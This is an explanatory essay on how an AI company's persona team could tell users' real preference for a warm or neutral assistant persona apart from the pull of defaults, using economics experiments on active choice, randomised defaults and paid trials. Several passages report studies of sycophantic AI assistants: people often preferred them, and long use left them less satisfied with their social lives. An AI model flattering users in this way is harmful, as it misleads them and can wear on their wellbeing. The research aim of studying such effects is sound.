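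The best argument for the earlier preference comes from Elster's *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983). In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. He stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference can't justify keeping them from him, although excluding him would do no harm if all that mattered were whether he gets what he wants. Elster calls such preferences *adaptive*. ChatGPT users on the Free plan who decide that they never needed a larger model may be doing the same as the fox.

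Users of the warm persona could have chosen the neutral one from the menu, so they don't strictly fit Elster's account of people who adapt their preferences to the options available. His objection still applies to the team's reasoning, because if people come to like whatever they are given, their liking it can't show that the company gave them the right thing. A company that profits from users' attachment also has a motive to encourage it.

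Colburn (2011) argues in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that adaptive preferences depend on influences the person can't be aware of, so she hasn't really decided on them for herself. A user might object on these grounds if she slowly came to need praise from an AI without suspecting that the default had anything to do with it. By contrast, a writer who deliberately trains herself to value blunt criticism knows why she wants it.

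But the preferences people had before using an AI may be no more independent than the ones they form while using it. People arrive with tastes formed by other assistants, by advertising or, as in Shi and colleagues' experiments, by an exaggerated fear of strangers. Giving their first answer priority just because it came first would favour whatever influenced them before they signed up.

The argument for respecting the later preference is that it belongs to the person who now has to live with the result. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child, hoping to make a fortune. As an adult, free of them, she loves the game, and stopping her from playing would harm her even though her preference began with coercion. Losing GPT-4o could likewise have harmed people who became attached to it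 while it was the default. Breakey also discusses a test proposed by the philosopher Donald Bruckner, under which a preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, however she came by it.

Colburn and Bruckner disagree about whether a preference's history matters, but the team could gather evidence relevant to both views by telling users how their preference arose. It could explain that they were given the warm persona by chance and that many people given the neutral one came to prefer that instead, then ask whether they still wanted theirs. Some would probably switch. Those who stayed would still prefer the warm persona after learning how they came to like it.

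How much weight the later preference deserves also depends on the decision. It should usually count for more when a company is deciding whether to take a persona away from users who are already attached to it, because they would lose something. It is a much poorer guide to what new users should start with, because they have no attachment yet and will probably form one to whichever default they get.

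## Study designs that separate preference from default

New users are the best people to study because they have not yet grown attached to a persona. The persona team could ask them to choose one, which takes one extra screen. It could also let them try both personas first, or randomise which one they start with and how easily they can change it. Varying more of these conditions can help the team learn more about users who would otherwise have kept the default.

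### Asking everyone to choose

Requiring people to make an active choice removes the default. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), Carroll, Choi and colleagues studied a large US financial company that had unintentionally used this design for its 401(k). Until November 1997, new staff had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join, and only 5% failed to return it. The company then moved to a telephone system that enrolled only staff who called.

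Three months into the job, 69% of the people who had to choose were in the plan, compared with 41% of those hired a year later, who had to phone to enroll. The gap shrank to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half. The later group took 30 months to reach 69%, and by then they were contributing about as much as similar colleagues had chosen on a form in their first weeks under the old system. This match is good evidence that the early choices reflected what people wanted. The early choices also showed less unexplained variation, so the deadline doesn't seem to have made people careless.

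The comparison wasn't randomised, and the company added loans and new investment funds at the same time as the telephone system. Carroll and colleagues think these changes made the plan more attractive to the later group. If so, active choice raised enrolment by more than the 28 points they measured.

The company treated the 5% who returned no form as having declined, so the plan still had a default, although nobody advertised it. Many more people may avoid answering online. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, randomly varied the cookie banners that American web users saw over a week. In ordinary browsing, closing the banner without choosing was the second most common response, after accepting all cookies. Most US websites treat closing the banner as acceptance, but 52.2% of participants thought it meant refusal. If the persona team puts a "Skip" button on its sign-up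 screen, it should report people who skip as a separate group, not as having chosen the persona they get.

Even when everybody answers, people who have never used a blunt assistant have to guess what "Candid" will be like.

### Choosing after a trial

In their fifth study, Ibrahim and colleagues let people try three assistants before choosing one. The participants, 500 American adults, described a personal situation and discussed it for three turns with each assistant. One assistant was sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and they appeared in random order as Models A, B and C. Asked which one they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% of participants picked the sycophantic assistant, compared with the roughly 33% expected if they had chosen at random.

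People who chose the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People were not detectably more likely to choose the assistant they tried first, so it did not act as a default.

This seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which making an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic made people like it slightly less. But Ibrahim and colleagues made their neutral assistant less validating than an ordinary chatbot by running its replies through the model a second time to remove affirming language. Both results fit Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that ordinary chatbots already give about as much validation as people like.

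Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough to protect people from sycophancy. That is probably right for the majority who chose the sycophantic assistant. But 45.4% chose something else, and some of them would presumably have kept the sycophantic assistant if it had been the default, so offering a choice could still help them.

After three turns, people have only a first impression and can't yet tell whether the advice was good. First impressions of warmth can also fade, as they did in Kirk and colleagues' month-long experiment.

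### Paying people to try the alternative

A longer trial is possible if people get something for taking part. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) investigated why Google handles about 90% of web searches. People might prefer it to Microsoft's Bing, or they might never have tried Bing or thought about the setting. The researchers recruited American desktop and laptop users and recorded their searches through a browser extension for two months. The results cover 1,461 people, 96% of whom used Google at the start.

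Each treatment for Google users removed a different set of obstacles to using Bing.

| Treatment | What it did | Bing's later share of searches |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing relevant to the choice | 1% |
| Active choice | Made people choose and helped them change the setting | 2.5% |
| Paid trial, then active choice | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then made people choose | 22% |
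| Paid change of default | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left people alone | 40% |

Active choice removed both effort and inattention as reasons to stay with the default, yet almost everyone stayed with Google. This result alone may understate the default's effect, because the active-choice group had no chance to learn what Bing was like to use. Of the people who were paid $10 to try Bing, 33% chose to keep it after the payments stopped. In a later survey of people who kept Bing after a paid trial, 66% said it was better than they had expected.

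The group that switched for two days shows how inattention can keep people on a new default. Among those who accepted the $10, Bing's share fell from 100% to 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. When the researchers asked people still using Bing why, 38% said they wanted to, while 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

The gap between 40% and 22% overstates the effect of inattention, because 81% of people agreed to use Bing for two days and only 58% agreed to use it for two weeks for the same $10. Among people who accepted, the final shares were 46% and 35%. This comparison is also inexact, because people willing to use Bing for two weeks probably disliked it less to begin with.

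Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to all these results. They estimate that 34% of users never pay attention to the setting, and that the effort of switching is negligible for the rest. If everyone paid attention, switched without effort and knew how good both search engines were, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%. So Google's default position inflates its share, but most people do prefer Google. The persona team might find the same about warmth.

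The design has two main weaknesses. The 33% can't be applied to people who refused the money, because they never tried Bing and were probably the most attached to Google. The trial also can't fully separate learning from habit, as 57% of those who kept Bing after the trial said they had got used to it. This distinction makes little difference to predicting market shares, which is what Allcott and colleagues wanted to do, but it matters more to the persona team, which wants to know whether a persona suits people or has just become familiar.

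### Randomising the default

The persona team could learn a lot without paying anyone by running the two-default experiment that Goldin and Reck's theory calls for. The team would randomly start new users on the warm or the neutral persona, show everyone the same toggle, and count how many users in each group have warmth on after a fixed time.

In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) worked with the mobile phone operator Roshan to run an experiment like this with 949 employees in Afghanistan. An open lottery decided whether each employee would, by default, put 5% of their salary or nothing into a savings account. Employees could change this simply by telling their human resources department, such as by text message. Two months after the launch, employees with the 5% default were 40 percentage points more likely to be saving.

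The lottery is worth copying because employees could see that the default wasn't advice. Only 6 of 472 employees actively chose to save 5%, and most of those who opted in chose the maximum of 10%. The persona team could likewise tell new users that it had picked their starting persona at random, but the message would draw attention to the setting.

Blumenstock and colleagues then tried several ways to get employees to reconsider. A consultation that helped them work out how much they would save at different rates had a significant effect on switching, but text messages about the default did not. The hard part for employees was apparently deciding what they wanted. The equivalent for a persona setting might be to show the same answer in both tones beside the toggle.

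Randomising the default still can't show what people prefer when their choice depends on the default. These people made up about 40% of employees in the savings experiment and 68% of users in the persona team's experiment.

### Making the toggle easier to reach

Some of the 68% would act on a preference if switching were easier. Goldin and Reck show how to learn what these people want by randomising both the default and how hard it is to change.

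Suppose the persona team's earlier results, 12% and 80%, came from a toggle deep in the settings menu. The team now adds two random groups of new users, one with each default, and gives both groups a one-tap toggle on the chat screen.

| | Buried toggle | One-tap toggle |
|---|---|---|
| End up warm when neutral is the default | 12% | 25% |
| End up warm when warm is the default | 80% | 55% |
| Consistently warm | 12% | 25% |
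| Consistently neutral | 20% | 45% |
| Swayed by the default | 68% | 30% |

The limits on the share of users who prefer warmth shrink from 12–80% to 25–55%, which a larger sample alone could not have achieved.

The easier toggle also made 38 more users in every 100 consistent. Of these, 13 turned out to be consistently warm and 25 consistently neutral, so 13/38, or about 34%, prefer warmth. To write this as a formula, let *Y*(*d*, *z*) be the share who end up warm, where *d* is 1 if warm is the default and 0 if neutral is, and *z* is 1 for the one-tap toggle and 0 for the buried one. The share of newly consistent users who prefer warmth is

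*S* = [*Y*(0, 1) − *Y*(0, 0)] / *K*

where *K* = [*Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 0)] − [*Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 1)].

*K* is the fall in the default effect, here 0.68 − 0.30 = 0.38, and the top line is 0.25 − 0.12 = 0.13.

Goldin and Reck (2018), in their *Online Appendix*, also give the variance of this estimate:

[(1 − *S*)/*K*]² × [*V*(0, 1) + *V*(0, 0)] + (*S*/*K*)² × [*V*(1, 1) + *V*(1, 0)]

The sampling variance of each percentage, *V*(*d*, *z*), is *Y*(1 − *Y*)/*n* for a group of *n* users. With 10,000 users in each of the four groups, the standard error of each percentage is between 0.3 and 0.5 points. The standard error of the 34% is 1.1 points, so its 95% confidence interval is about 32% to 36%.

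The precision depends heavily on *K*. If the new toggle had made only 4 in every 100 users consistent, with similar tastes, the standard error would have been about 9 points. Goldin and Reck warn that the estimate may also be biased when *K* is small. A slightly more visible button may therefore not be enough, and it is better to vary the number of steps. Farronato and colleagues found that changing the order or colour of the options on cookie banners had little effect, while hiding "reject all" behind extra clicks reduced rejections by 17.8% on websites they asked people to visit and 9.4% in ordinary browsing.

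This comparison also tests whether consistent choosers have similar preferences to everyone else. With the buried toggle, 37.5% of consistent choosers preferred warmth, close to the 34% among users who chose consistently only when the toggle was easier to use. If that slight decline continued linearly through the remaining 30% of users, about 34% of all users would prefer warmth. For a majority to prefer warmth, more than 83% of the users still swayed by the default would have to prefer it, compared with 56% before the team added the one-tap toggle.

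The results could have been very different. In Goldin and Reck's hypothetical data-sharing example, 53% of people who choose consistently at first want to share their data, compared with only 25% of those who become consistent when choosing gets easier. A company that relied on the first group would be wrong about what most people want.

The calculation needs Goldin and Reck's four assumptions to hold for each version of the toggle, and chance must decide who gets which version. It also needs two further assumptions:

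1. *An easier toggle never makes anyone less consistent.* Some people may tap a prominent button out of curiosity and forget to tap it again. They would end up with the opposite of whichever persona they started with, which makes them contrarians. The team could reduce this problem by ignoring the first few days and counting which persona people use a month later.
2. *The toggle doesn't change which persona people prefer.* This would fail if, for example, seeing the word "warm" above every conversation made the assistant's kindness feel fake. The team could check by asking a sample of users with each toggle to rate the same replies.

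A one-tap toggle also makes it easy to use both personas, perhaps neutral for spreadsheets and warm for a bad day. Someone who does this doesn't have a single preference that the count could measure. The team should record how often people switch and for which tasks, because it may be best to offer both.

### Paying people to switch

All these percentages count a mild preference the same as a strong one. Offering people money to switch can measure how strong their preference is. In the search experiment, an offer of $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share to 31%, $10 to 64%, and $25 to 74%. So about three in ten Google users hardly minded which search engine they used, while about a quarter wouldn't change even for $25. With 74 people in the $1 group and 90 in the $25 group, each of those two figures could be off by around 10 points.

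Allcott and colleagues' model implies that the median Chrome user would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after already using it for two weeks. This small change in preference alters many users' choices because so many of them are nearly indifferent. A large swing in an AI persona's popularity could matter just as little to the users involved.

The persona team could offer users randomly chosen subscription discounts for switching to the other persona for two weeks. It should make the offer to users of both personas, since some of the discount they require compensates them for the hassle of switching. Suppose that of every 100 users, 34 prefer warmth and would need an average of $6 to give it up, while 66 prefer neutral and would need an average of $1. Dropping warmth would cost the users who prefer it $204 in total, and dropping neutral would cost the users who prefer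 it $66. If the company could keep only one persona, it should therefore keep warmth, even though about two-thirds of users prefer neutral.

If the team randomised the default as well as the payment, it could estimate how much people value each persona apart from the default's influence. Goldin and Reck show how to do this, if we also assume that the default doesn't change the order of people from most to least keen on an option. In Afghanistan, Blumenstock and colleagues randomised both the default and a bonus of 0%, 25% or 50% of whatever employees saved. The default raised participation by about as much as the 50% bonus did.

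A dollar means more to some people than to others, so payments give the preferences of richer users too much weight. People who take surveys for money, like Allcott and colleagues' participants, may also be unusually willing to switch for it. Offering people money to use a persona might also make them suspect something is wrong with it.

### Asking again after weeks of use

A company can check whether a choice lasts by asking again. Among people who completed the paid Bing trial, Bing's share was 38% in the week after they chose and 35% in the last week of the experiment, which suggests that few regretted their decision.

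After six months, Blumenstock and colleagues ended the bonuses and asked every employee to decide whether to go on saving. Overall, 45% chose to continue, but participation was 25% higher among those who had started with the 5% default. This choice had no default, yet the one employees had been randomly assigned six months earlier still affected it. Employees who had been saving may have learned that they could manage on a little less each month, or formed a habit.

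After six months, each group would know only one persona well, so the original default could still influence an active choice. The persona team could give everyone two weeks with the other persona before asking them to choose. If the two groups then made similar choices, the earlier gap was probably due to inexperience with the other persona rather than habit or a changed standard.

### The cost to users

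Participants in Farronato and colleagues' study spent an average of 7.34 seconds on a plain cookie banner. The researchers estimate that if every website showed one, the time spent would be worth about $4 per person per week. Comparing personas would probably take longer, but the team needs to ask only once and doesn't need to ask everyone. At 7.34 seconds each, questioning 40,000 people would take about 82 hours in total, compared with about two million hours for a billion people.

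Interrupting everyone to ask for a choice may still be worthwhile as a permanent part of the product. Carroll and colleagues conclude that active choice works best when people want very different things and tend to put off deciding, while defaults work better when people know too little to choose well. Choosing a persona seems to fit the case for active choice, provided that people can see examples.

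Random assignment has a different drawback, which is that some users will start with a persona that suits them less. Allcott and colleagues estimate that making Bing the default on every browser would cost users an average of $73 a year each, because many who strongly prefer Google would never switch back. If browsers started with Bing and later required everyone to choose, users would be about as well off as they are now, and many more of them would have tried both search engines. The persona team could likewise end its experiment by prompting users to choose a persona.

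If the product already hides the setting in a menu, the team can test a buried toggle without making it harder for anyone to switch than before, by leaving the setting there for half the users and making it easier to find for the others. A stricter limit should apply to the personas. Three weeks with Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic assistant left people less satisfied with their social lives than three weeks with the neutral one. A company with similar evidence about a persona shouldn't assign it to thousands of new users just to find out how many would keep it.

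Avoiding experiments is also risky. If a company gives all its users the same untested default, it may be giving everyone the worse option, and it may never find out.

### What to publish with an opt-out rate

Most of the problems with published figures would be easier to spot if companies added five facts to any opt-out rate:

1. *The default*, including any changes to it during the period, even if its label stayed the same.
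2. *Who was eligible.* The percentage should cover only people who could have switched, and should include those who later left.
3. *The steps needed to switch*, counted from the screen where people normally use the product, and whether anything told them that the setting existed.
4. *Time since first use*, because opt-out rates can keep rising for months, as they did in Madrian and Shea's pension plan.
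5. *The rate under the other default*, preferably from a random group of users over the same period.

The fifth is the most valuable and the only one that requires an experiment. A company that has never tried the other default could still publish the first four and say that it doesn't know the fifth.

The persona team could make the full statement in three sentences: "We randomly assigned 10,000 new users to a warm persona and another 10,000 to a neutral one, and all of them could switch in four steps from the chat screen. After six months, 20% of those who started with the warm persona had switched to neutral, and 12% of those who started with the neutral one had switched to warm. These figures include people who stopped using the product."
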